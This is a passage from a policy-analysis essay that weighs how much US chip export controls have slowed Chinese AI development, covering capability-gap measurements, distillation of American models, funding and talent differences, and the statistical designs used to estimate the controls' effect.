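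A backward-looking gap grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model. In Epoch's table, the best Chinese score reached 145.3 in July 2025 with Alibaba's Qwen3 and was still there in December. Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.2 had all come out by then, with scores between 144.6 and 145.3. Counting from o3's release, the gap was 3.3 months on 25 July and 7.5 months on 1 December. (Epoch's published minimum is four months, so its own series must match or date these models a little differently.)

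Analysts tend to measure the gap just after an impressive Chinese model appears, which is when the gap is smallest. Averaging the gap over all days, or fitting a trend line, avoids this problem. Even then, only two or three Chinese models may set a new national record in a year, so one early or late release can change the result by months.

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's interval for Qwen3-Max runs from 139.8 to 153.2. The model was at least seven and a half months behind when it came out in September 2025 if its true score was at the bottom of that range, but ahead of every American model then on sale if it was at the top. Qwen3-Max is an extreme case, but intervals of five or six points are common, and five points correspond to about four months of progress.

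How much a country appears to have improved can also depend on the test. Kimi K2 Thinking scores 6.5 points higher on Epoch's index than DeepSeek V3.1, which was released less than three months earlier. But CAISI tested both models and called the improvement modest.

### Open-weight models and Chinese models

News reports often treat the lag of open-weight models as China's lag. Chinese and open-weight models overlap, but Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen3-Max private, and OpenAI published those of gpt-oss-120b. The open-weight lag overstates China's lag if China's best model is closed, and understates it if the best open-weight model is American.

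The error has probably been small recently, because the leading open-weight models of mid-2026, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, were Chinese, and Qwen3-Max scored only 0.02 points more than Alibaba's open-weight model of July 2025. The period and the matching rule matter more. Epoch's seven-month lag for China is an average since 2023, while its four-month lag for open-weight models covers only 2026 and uses the lenient rule. Reading the two figures as a sequence would suggest a rapid catch-up that neither series shows. An earlier Epoch page gave an average open-weight lag of three months, so on that measure the gap has, if anything, grown slightly.

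### Hard tasks

An average over many subjects can hide a larger gap on long, difficult tasks, some of which matter most for security. AISI tests models on short exercises and on a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short exercises, GLM-5.2 was four months behind and DeepSeek V4 Pro was five. On the network attack, GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a seven-month-old American model that was not among the best at the time, so its gap was longer than seven months. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests and can't tell whether a model failed because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task.

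Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but remained well behind the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed 17 steps of the same attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a second test, models had to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control in about 20 cases and K3 in none. K3's overall cyber score is less certain than the others because it comes from the second test alone. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman and McGuire, 2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations interprets the assessment as showing a gap of about six months and estimates that China is 6 to 8 months behind overall.

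The gap can also be smaller on cyber tasks. CAISI found GLM-5.2 six months behind overall but four months behind on cyber, where it matched Opus 4.6 from February 2026. The cyber gap may look smaller partly because frontier models had not yet made their large gains. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of the largest gains it has measured, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It warns that its figures don't predict how soon open-weight models will match them. If matching them takes a long time, the measured gap will keep growing even though nothing about the Chinese models has changed.

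### What a steady gap can show

Apart from the extremes, most broad measurements since 2023 put China five to eight months behind. You might conclude that the controls have had no effect, since the gap has neither closed nor opened up. But the same gap fits very different histories, as these invented figures show:

| | Gap in 2023 | Gap in 2026 with controls | Gap in 2026 without controls | Delay caused by controls |
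|---|---|---|---|---|
| The controls do nothing | 7 months | 7 months | 7 months | None |
| The controls cancel a catch-up | 7 months | 7 months | 2 months | 5 months |

Only the first two columns of figures are observable, and they are the same in both rows. Choosing between the rows requires evidence about whether Chinese developers would have caught up without the controls. Epoch's series begins in 2023, after the first controls, so it can't be used to compare the gap before and after they began.

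The measurements of China's lag are also too imprecise to detect the two to five months of capability delay that the compute estimates imply. Using release dates instead of completion dates can change the measured gap by almost four months, and using different tests can change it by six.

The measured gap puts a limit on how much the controls can have achieved. If they have delayed China's best models by 18 months, and those models are seven months behind, then without the controls China would be 11 months ahead of the United States. If that seems implausible, the delay can't be much longer than the gap, which is about seven months by release date and perhaps ten by completion date. This limit applies only to the quality of the best models, not to the number of copies China can run.

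A gap that stays the same in months can also hide a growing difference in what the models can do. If progress doubles in speed, a follower that stays seven months behind trails by twice as much capability as before. Scores on Epoch's index started rising faster in 2024, though *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* warns that this may partly reflect how the tests are built.

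## Separating the restrictions from distillation, money and other causes

The export controls are only one reason Chinese models trail American ones. Chinese developers also have less money and give away many of their best models, though they narrow the gap somewhat by learning from their rivals. An estimate of the controls' effect has to exclude the effects of causes that would have acted anyway, which is difficult because the controls also change some of those causes.

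### From chips to models

The direct path is short. With fewer chips, a developer trains smaller models, tries fewer ideas and serves fewer users. The controls also act in less direct ways:

- A developer that can't serve more customers earns less, so it has less to spend on chips, data and staff.
- A developer short of chips has more reason to train on a rival's outputs.
- The shortage pushes developers towards efficient methods, and pushes Chinese companies and the government towards making their own chips.
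- Chips that China cannot buy are available to American companies, whose models then improve faster and give Chinese developers more to copy.

Lost revenue makes Chinese models worse, while copying, efficient methods and domestic chips offset part of the loss. All of these count as part of the controls' effect. Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution, who testified to a House committee in April, thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up China's chip development later.

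Other causes of China's lag, such as the wealth of American investors and where researchers want to live, have little to do with the controls. They would leave China somewhat behind even under free trade, so they belong in both the actual and the counterfactual path.

### When the follower learns from the leader

Unrestricted AI developers help restricted ones progress, which affects comparisons between China and the United States. Statisticians call this interference. It also occurs in a vaccine trial if vaccinated and unvaccinated people live together. The vaccinated people infect others less often, so the unvaccinated also stay healthier and the vaccine looks weaker than it is.

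In an extreme hypothetical case, Chinese developers could reproduce any American model in exactly six months, however many chips they had. The gap would then be six months whatever the controls did. The Chinese models would still depend on the many chips in American data centres used to develop the original models. A gap that held steady as the controls tightened would therefore not show that chips hardly matter for AI progress.

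A counterfactual therefore has to specify what Chinese developers can copy. If the question is whether to keep the controls, the comparison should assume that they can copy American models both with and without the controls. How far China would get on its own is a separate question.

Interference matters even more for limits on the leading developers. ChinaTalk supposes that following the leader is worth about six months to China. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the balance between the two might hardly change. The basic formula for the lag leaves this out because it treats the follower's progress as independent of the leader's.

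### What followers can take

ChinaTalk calls all this "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding behind one another. Anson Ho of Epoch AI considers three sources of efficiency: inventing better methods, reproducing the leaders' methods, and using the leaders' models. He asks whether each helps developers with little compute more than those with a lot. He sees no reason to expect developers with few chips to invent better methods faster, so most of the argument is about the other two.

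Followers learn methods from publications and gossip, or work them out from what a rival reveals. After OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, several developers built their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though its figure for o1 is a guess. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of release might need three months to train a model with it. The leaders also read Chinese papers and can study Chinese models whose weights are public. Ho cites an economic study in which a 10% rise in research spending by firms with similar technology raised a firm's own market value by 2 to 3%. He doubts that such spillovers could make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

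A leader also shows its followers what is worth building. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a source who believes that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars. The company had also considered nuclear fusion and air taxis.

Other things spread too:

- Developers buy datasets and training environments, which are sets of tasks on which a model can practise and receive a score. According to ChinaTalk, leading companies pay a premium for the newest ones, and sellers often offer them more widely and cheaply months later. This favours followers, since a leader that waited for the discount would stop leading.
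- Researchers who change jobs take knowledge with them, but they move in both directions. Ho notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, so this may help the leaders more.
- Theft of a model's weights would give a follower the whole model at once, while a leader gains little by stealing a weaker one. CNAS (2026) says American companies have invested heavily in preventing it. The estimates below don't put a separate figure on theft.

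Ho finds distillation the most convincing explanation for how developers with little compute keep up. It favours followers because the leader has no rival with a stronger model to copy.

### How much compute distillation saves

DeepSeek used R1 to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. AIME and MATH are mathematics tests, and GPQA is a graduate-level science test. Size here means the number of active weights, the ones a model uses for each token.

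| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Ho estimates that distillation reduced the initial training compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA and by orders of magnitude on MATH. The smallest student model keeps most of its teacher's MATH score but gets 34% on GPQA, where guessing among four answers would give 25%.

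Distillation also takes little data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or some four billion tokens. An Economist article in Hindustan Times reports that this training raised one small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%.

Evidence from a wider range of tests is thinner. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's small models, distilled from larger ones, seem to have several times fewer weights and do only slightly worse on many tests. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Ho tentatively concludes from this that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

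None of these examples closely resembles a Chinese developer learning from an American rival. DeepSeek had all of R1's reasoning, but American companies hide much of their models' reasoning. Most of the student models were also far smaller than their teacher, whereas a Chinese developer at the frontier wants a model about as good as the one it copies.

### How many months that is worth

The Institute for Progress expects compute alone to give the United States a 13-month lead, and estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk says the institute calibrated the 6.5-month figure against evidence such as the R1 experiments, and calls such evidence useful but scarce.

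The estimate is much less precise than it looks. It corresponds to a fourfold saving in compute, but Ho's "several-fold" could also mean twofold, which would be worth about three months, or eightfold, which would be worth about ten.

The observed lag of about seven months doesn't confirm IFP's estimate, because the predicted lag of 13 months is also uncertain. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the predicted lag is only nine months, which leaves a difference of two months to attribute to distillation.

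ChinaTalk takes the observed lag, adds what China gains from following, and concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow at all. It suspects that the gain is somewhat larger than IFP's 6.5 months, because followers do more than distill. It also thinks late American releases hide another two months of the lead, which would bring the total to over 15 months. Saif Khan estimates that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation, which would make distillation worth somewhat less than three to six months.

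China's steady lag behind the US is weak evidence that it depends on copying. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* infers this dependence by arguing that a steady lag of a few months fits a regular cycle of distillation and release better than independent innovation. But two countries that never copied each other would also stay a constant distance apart if their compute and algorithms grew at the same rates, and Ho guesses that a fairly stable compute ratio explains most of the pattern.

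### The case for Chinese research

Chan told the committee that distillation does not fully explain China's progress and can improve models only so much. He pointed to research published by Chinese companies. DeepSeek designed a form of sparse attention that Z.ai also adopted, and Moonshot found a more efficient way for a model to handle up to a million tokens of text at once. According to Ahmed, several leading Chinese developers also deny that their advances come from distillation.

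In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, argues that distillation isn't a crucial factor and that its effect would be hard to measure in months. Training on another model's outputs is a research problem, and some teacher models unexpectedly make the student model worse. The best models now also need reinforcement learning at scale, in which a model learns from its own attempts. Producing those attempts takes most of the compute, and another company's model can't produce them. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly describes distilled data as mostly a starting point for reinforcement learning, which produces the large gains.

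These objections make a convincing case that Chinese developers do more than copy. They are less useful for estimating how long the same developers would take without distillation, since a good starting point can save months even if most of the improvement comes later. The time saved also depends on what developers would do instead of distilling. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* argues that Chinese experts could write training data as good as any that American companies buy, but that distillation is far cheaper. If so, an end to distillation would hurt Chinese developers most at first, and less once China had built up its own supply of data.

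Distillation may also improve test scores more than usefulness. A White House memorandum from April 2026 claimed that distilled models match the originals on select benchmarks without reproducing their full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this was true a few months earlier but no longer holds consistently, and gives the cyber skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1 as an example. To the extent the memorandum is right, distillation narrows the gap in benchmark scores more than the gap in overall performance.

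### What Anthropic has disclosed

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. According to Helen Toner's (2026) testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the alleged distillation involved more than 24,000 accounts and 16 million interactions. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the interactions and DeepSeek for 150,000. Lambert thinks DeepSeek's share would have had a negligible effect on its next model. He estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. A comparable training stage for Olmo 3 used 20 billion tokens.

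Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes larger campaigns. The daily averages here assume that each campaign ran for the whole period.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
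| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The totals are hard to compare because they cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average is more than three times as high. The increase since February could also reflect better detection.

An exchange isn't necessarily a training example either. According to Anthropic, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests from its own customers to Claude over ten days and showed the customers Claude's answers. If that is right, American chips were serving a Chinese company's users, and no count of Chinese compute would include those chips.

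Anthropic competes with these companies, so it is an interested party. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* notes that the figures released up to June were a provider's allegations, which nobody had independently verified. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, finds that Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 describe distillation in detail, including unauthorised distillation. These papers support the claim that the practice is common, but they don't confirm Anthropic's numbers.

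American companies have since made distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers now collect 90 to 99% less data. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Hindustan Times reports that these measures might cost Anthropic 5 to 7% of its revenue.

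A 99% reduction in the 190 million exchanges in September's disclosure would still leave 1.9 million, more than twice the number of examples in DeepSeek's R1 experiments. Those that remain may be less useful without the reasoning, although ChinaTalk points out that customers can still see the code an American model writes and the actions it takes. Anthropic itself expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards.

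### Would they copy without the controls?

Distillation is partly a response to the chip shortage. A developer with enough chips could generate training data on its own. Lambert argues that when a company has money but can't buy enough chips, paying for another company's model is one of the few ways to get more compute. CNAS notes that distillation uses American infrastructure and leaves Chinese developers' limited compute free for other work. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that some laboratories distilled from Claude "just to be fast" because they were short of both chips and good data.

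But Chinese developers would surely do some distillation even without the chip controls. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* says the main reason is a lack of data, which the controls don't restrict. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* mentions that Zyphra, an American AI company that can buy any chip it can afford, also prefers distilling from models to hiring people to write data.

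In July 2026 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that the company would not distill other companies' models, and he acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result. Chinese media paraphrased him as saying that distillation lets a company keep closing the gap but makes it hard to overtake the leader. His acknowledgment suggests that distillation matters even to a company with a relatively large amount of compute. It doesn't show how much, since ByteDance's models could be falling behind for other reasons.

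One company's decision not to distill American models may also have little effect on China's best model. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model's skills into its own model, others can distill from that model instead.

### Money, data centres, talent and open release

Money is the most obvious competing explanation. According to Chan, Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba's yearly figure is about a ninth of the average for those four. American companies were richer than Chinese ones before October 2022, so a large part of this difference would exist without the controls. The controls probably caused some of it, because a shortage of chips also limits revenue. Lambert's remark about laboratories with more money than they can spend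 on compute suggests that money isn't the tightest limit for some developers.

The American data-centre boom can make the controls look more effective than they are. Epoch AI describes it as larger than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme were at their peaks. Suppose that American compute triples in a year and Chinese compute doubles, as it would have without the controls. The ratio of American to Chinese compute rises by half, but the controls caused none of that increase. Most of the boom would have happened without them, because American companies expect to sell what they build, though access to chips that China couldn't buy may have helped a little.

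China is much closer to the United States in talent. Hindustan Times reports that more than half of the top AI researchers, measured by papers at the NeurIPS conference, are of Chinese origin, but many of them work in the United States. 80,000 Hours says a growing number now stay in China. Differences in pay and universities predate the controls, but the controls could still affect where researchers work. Ambitious researchers want large clusters, which could draw them away from China, but a national effort to become self-sufficient may also attract them to it.

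Open release speeds up worldwide adoption of Chinese models and lets Chinese laboratories build on each other's work faster, according to USCC's *Two Loops* (2026). But it is hard to charge much for a model that anyone can download. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights, and seven of those were Chinese. Yet sellers of closed models took 96% of the revenue there between May and September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

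Companies would publish some model weights even without export controls, as Meta did. Baidu released the weights of ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek's example. But a chip shortage makes open release more attractive, because a company that can't serve many users loses less by letting them run the model elsewhere. Alibaba, which has more chips than most Chinese developers, keeps its best models closed.

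Recorded Future (2025) judged that China trailed the United States, or did not clearly lead, in every area it examined, including funding, talent and compute. Because these disadvantages occur together, we can't tell how much each disadvantage contributes to China's lag in AI just by comparing the two countries.

### Why you shouldn't adjust for everything

An analyst can isolate the effect of the controls by holding fixed the other causes that would have been the same without them. If the controls changed a cause, holding it fixed removes part of their effect from the estimate. Statisticians call this post-treatment bias, and it can make the controls look weaker or stronger than they were.

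Adjusting for spending can understate the effect of the restrictions if they also reduce how much companies spend. The AI Futures Project estimates that sanctions raise the price of compute by 60%. For a company with a fixed budget, that would delay capability by about 2.2 months at IFP's growth rate. If the sanctions also lowered revenue, and this reduced budgets by a fifth, Chinese companies would have 0.8/1.6, or half, of the compute they would have had otherwise, and the delay would be 3.2 months. Adjusting for spending would omit almost a third of that delay.

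Copying can make the controls look too strong. Let k be the leader's compute advantage, and let m be the number by which copying in effect multiplies the follower's chips. The lag in years is then

lag = ln(k/m) / ln G

where G is the yearly growth in effective compute, here 13. In this example k = 16 and m = 4 are IFP's figures for today, and the other values are invented.

| | Compute ratio k | Copying multiplier m | China's lag |
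|---|---|---|---|
| With controls | 16 | 4 | 6.5 months |
| Without controls, same copying | 8 | 4 | 3.2 months |
| Without controls, less copying | 8 | 2 | 6.5 months |

If Chinese developers would have copied just as much under free trade, the controls delayed them by about three months. If they would have copied only half as effectively, because they had enough chips to produce their own data, the controls didn't delay them at all. An analyst who holds copying fixed would report a three-month delay in both cases.

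The safest figures to adjust for are those from before October 2022, such as a company's size and revenue, because the controls can't have changed them. For copying, an analyst can report the delay both with m fixed and with m responding to the shortage. The estimate with m fixed is more useful for predicting what happens if American companies stop distillation.

### A small gap and a large effect

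In this example, the controls took away half of China's compute, and Chinese developers trail by 6.5 months. Without any copying of American models, they would trail by 13 months with the controls and by almost ten without them, a difference of about three months. If copying would have been the same without the controls, those three months make up half of the 6.5-month lag, a bigger share than they would be without copying, because copying shortens the total. If copying instead grew in response to the controls, enough to offset the lost compute, the loss does not show up in the lag, but Chinese developers have become twice as dependent on American models.

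Copying a model also doesn't provide the chips to run it, so a company with a sixteenth of its rival's chips can still run only about a sixteenth as many copies. This helps explain how Heim can expect Chinese models to match American ones and still say that the controls have substantially slowed China's progress.

The gap may widen in 2027, and Ahmed reports an estimate that it could grow from 3–6 months to about nine months. But the rule on rented compute took effect in November 2026, soon after American companies tightened their defences against distillation, so a wider gap would be poor evidence of what either measure did on its own. It would help to compare developers affected by different measures, such as one that rented most of its chips but distilled little and one that distilled heavily on chips it owned.

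## Using sudden changes in chip supply as tests

Chip restrictions start on known dates, while wealth, talent and research methods usually change gradually. If Chinese AI progress slowed soon after one of those dates and nothing else changed at the time, the restriction would be the likely cause. Economists have three standard designs for such tests. Each relies on an assumption about how Chinese AI would have progressed without the restriction, and all three assumptions are weak in China's case.

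### Three designs and their assumptions

A before-and-after comparison measures how fast Chinese models improved before and after a rule. It assumes the old pace would have continued without the rule, so the estimate includes the effect of anything else that changed in those years.

Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in a group that the rule does not affect:

effect = (China after − China before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

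The two groups can start at different levels, but the design assumes that they would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Economists call this the parallel-trends assumption. In this invented example, the figures are points gained per year on a capability index:

| | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 10 | 12 | +2 |
| United States | 10 | 15 | +5 |

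The before-and-after comparison suggests that the rule sped up China's progress by two points a year, but difference-in-differences suggests that the rule slowed it by three. If an unrelated investment boom added three points to American progress in the same years, the true effect may be zero.

The United States is a poor comparison group for China because American companies can buy the chips that China can't, and Chinese developers learn from American models. Two countries are also too few. Chance events tend to average out in a study of thousands of firms, but with one country on each side, a single laboratory's breakthrough can change the result, and the data don't show how large such effects usually are.

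Synthetic control builds an artificial comparison from several countries. The analyst chooses weights w so that the weighted average matches China's record before the rule, then measures how far China departs from it afterwards:

effect at time t = Y_China(t) − [w₁Y₁(t) + w₂Y₂(t) + …]

This method assumes that a mixture of countries that tracked China before the rule would have kept tracking it without the rule. Checking this requires a long record from before the rule and several countries that resemble China. Epoch AI's comparison of China and the United States begins in 2023, after the first controls, and no third country has developers at a similar level. Any mixture that matched China would have to rely heavily on the United States, which brings back the same problems.

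Timing complicates all three designs. The rules came in overlapping steps, so the period after one rule is also the period before the next. Companies that expect a rule buy chips early, which raises their compute just before it and softens the drop afterwards. Chips also take a long time to affect models. A chip that a company couldn't buy in late 2023 would have taken months to reach a data centre, and might then have helped train a model released in late 2024 or 2025. Even a large effect would therefore appear as a gradual bend in the trend, probably after the next rule took effect.

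### Why October 2022 is a poor test

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 54 days after the first chip controls, and companies in both the United States and China then put far more money into language models. Comparing Chinese AI before and after the controls can therefore make the controls seem to have sped it up. A comparison with the United States can overstate how much the controls slowed China, because the American boom was larger. Statistical adjustment can't reliably separate the effects of two events this close together if those effects take a year or more to appear.

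The starting date isn't clear either. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) lists a US measure from August 2022 that already restricted Nvidia's exports of AI chips to China. The October rule took away little processing speed while the H800 remained on sale.

October 2023 is a better date, because processing speed did become scarcer. But existing chips could keep running. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) note in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that DeepSeek used H800s for its V3 and R1 models. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that supports the controls, argues in *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) that DeepSeek's flagship models relied on older A100 capacity or on chips rented abroad. In either case, the October 2023 rule did not take away the chips that DeepSeek used, so the success of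 those models is weak evidence about the rule's effect.

The halt to H20 sales in April 2025 was so sudden that it left Nvidia with a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock, as Jin and colleagues mention. But companies mainly use the H20 to serve users, so any effect would appear in prices and waiting times before the quality of the best models. Beijing also soon began discouraging purchases, which made the effect of the halt harder to isolate.

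### What economists have measured

Economists have used these designs to study how export controls affect companies, trade, patents and research. None of these studies measures how capable AI models are, so they offer only indirect evidence on whether the controls slow AI progress.

A US rule of June 2007 that restricted exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses is a useful precedent. BIS first listed 77 product categories, then dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported restricted products before 2007 with firms that had imported only the dropped ones, 10,382 firms in all. Relative to the second group, the first group's imports of the restricted products from the United States fell by about 90%, its research spending rose by 49% and its patent applications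 rose by 41%, but its sales fell by 3.4%.

BIS dropped those 18 categories for reasons such as limited military use, so the two groups of firms may have differed in other ways. When Liu and colleagues matched firms more closely, the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant. The increase in total patents was also not significant when they used a method related to synthetic control, although both estimates stayed positive.

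The affected firms' Chinese suppliers saw a narrower effect. Their patenting related to the restricted products more than quadrupled, but only from about 0.02 to 0.09 patents a year per supplier. This somewhat supports Jensen Huang's argument that controls encourage Chinese chipmakers. It is weak evidence about AI developers, because they need large numbers of working chips and a supplier's patents don't provide those.

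*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) uses financial data from 2012 to 2024 to compare Chinese firms on the Entity List with other Chinese firms. BIS uses the list to name organisations that need a licence for nearly all American technology. Being put on the list reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and assets by 36%, but it did not significantly worsen the measures that predict bankruptcy.

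These results probably overstate the loss to China as a whole. If customers moved from a listed firm to an unlisted one, the comparison counts that business twice, as a loss for the first firm and a gain for the second. Albertson and colleagues also couldn't see whether listed firms had set up new companies to get around the restrictions. They cite several papers that found more research and patenting at listed firms, though not all research on the list agrees.

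Bonnet and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre studied monthly trade in 32 categories of chips and related goods from January 2017 to August 2024. They compared exports affected by the US controls with exports of other products and exports to other destinations. American chip exports to China fell by 21%, while exports of chipmaking equipment from other countries rose by 66%, or about $11.5 billion a year. EU exports of this equipment more than doubled. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own equipment controls in 2023, so some of the increase may be Chinese companies stockpiling. The rise became clear only after about eight months. Trade data record goods as they cross a border, so an effect on AI models would probably take much longer to appear.

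Evidence on research is less direct. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) reports that patent applications by Americans in China fell by 12 to 40% in restricted fields compared with other fields. *US chip embargos threaten Chinese civilian science*, an article written soon after the first controls, predicted that Chinese AI researchers would suffer first. Publication figures show no obvious collapse. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) attributes about 38% of all AI publications and 48% of the most cited ones to China. But most academic papers don't need thousands of chips, and these figures don't show what China's share would have been without the controls.

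Jin and colleagues come closest to measuring AI development. They counted how often programmers copied projects on the software site GitHub in the weeks around four US policy announcements between August 2022 and December 2024. Weekly copies of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project among Chinese programmers and by 0.012 among Americans. They also compared these projects with unrelated software projects. The short windows help exclude other events, since the five weeks after the October 2022 announcement end before ChatGPT appeared. But the window after 2 December 2024 includes the release of DeepSeek-V3, which would have drawn attention to language-model projects anyway. Jin and colleagues guessed programmers' countries from the time of day they were active, which can't separate China from other countries with similar working hours.

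They also found that Chinese researchers published more about saving compute after 2022, relative to Americans. This measure is a difference in numbers of papers, so it also rises if China publishes more about AI in general. Neither result shows whether the extra work made Chinese models better.

### What developers say and do

Developers know things about their own chip shortages that statisticians don't, but they also have reasons to exaggerate or play down the effects. FDD cites Chinese founders who named export controls, rather than money or engineers, as their main obstacle. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said something similar in 2024. He is credible about his own company, partly because his remark helped American supporters of the controls. But a hedge fund he had founded was paying for DeepSeek, so he had less reason than most founders to worry about money. He also didn't say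 how much sooner DeepSeek would have reached the same results with more chips.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) draws the opposite lesson from DeepSeek's success and from the advanced phone that Huawei released in 2023 despite the controls. Both products show that the controls did not stop Chinese companies, but not when the companies would have released such products under free trade. FDD has a similar problem when it treats the black market as proof that the controls are working. Its supporters would surely also welcome a small black market as proof, so the existence of smuggling can't show whether the controls work.

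After the rule on rented compute came out on 16 November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China", according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. He expected it to slow development of the company's next model. The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue* reports that, on the same call, Tencent's strategy chief said cloud revenue would hardly suffer because the cloud business mostly serves users and can do that on a small number of Chinese chips.

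Both statements suit a company talking to investors. The one about revenue reassures them, and the one about training prepares them for a late model and blames Washington in advance. The statement about training is still more believable, because admitting a delay hurts the company. Tencent's capital expenditure rose from 52.8 billion yuan in the second quarter to 81.4 billion in the third, just before the rule. If part of that increase went on early chip purchases, the rule will affect Tencent later than smaller companies.

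Alibaba's cloud and AI revenue grew by 53% in the year to the third quarter. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, now expects growth of 30 to 45% (Sean 2026, *Alibaba Cloud*), a forecast that outsiders can check. Wu has also said that Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on its own chips (Fong, *Alibaba bets on T-Head chips as US closes remote AI compute loophole*). Alibaba has a commercial interest in making those chips look good, so an independent test of the finished model will be better evidence than the announcement. It would also help to know which chips Alibaba used for each part of the training.

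The Business Times reports that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion weights, in November. On 23 November Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter of the size. Most of GLM-5.5's delay can't be evidence that the chip rule is working, because the rule took effect too late to explain much of a missed November date, and existing operators have until February to get licences. A source blames part of the delay on American defences against distillation. Only a further delay would point to the chip rule, and even then the source might prefer to blame Washington for ordinary engineering problems.

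Moonshot's actions are better evidence than anyone's statements because they cost money. It reportedly gave up a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. According to The Business Times, it is also looking for chips to rent in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. The newspaper also reports that Moonshot has begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's have become harder to use. These changes suggest that Moonshot expects real losses of compute and data, although it could still replace some of what it loses.

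Companies that only build products on top of AI models are much less worried. The founder of an education company told AFP that few such firms train their own models, and that those that do need little computing power. In the same report (The Straits Times, *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*), a Shanghai venture capitalist called the combined chip and distillation measures a "total lockdown" in the short term. His online essay about them circulated widely before it disappeared. If China's censors remove gloomy assessments, the statements outsiders can read will be too optimistic.

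Nearly everyone quoted in these reports expects the restrictions to speed up the switch to Chinese chips. Chinese executives have a political reason to say so, since their government also wants that switch. FDD points out that China set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, long before the AI chip controls, so Chinese chipmaking would have kept growing to some extent anyway.

DeepSeek may provide a better test. The press reported in 2025 that DeepSeek had struggled to train a model on Huawei's chips, and it is now reportedly using them for its next flagship model. Paul Triolo told VOA that it would be clear in 2027 whether Huawei-based systems can stay reliable through long training runs.

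### A test for the November 2026 rule
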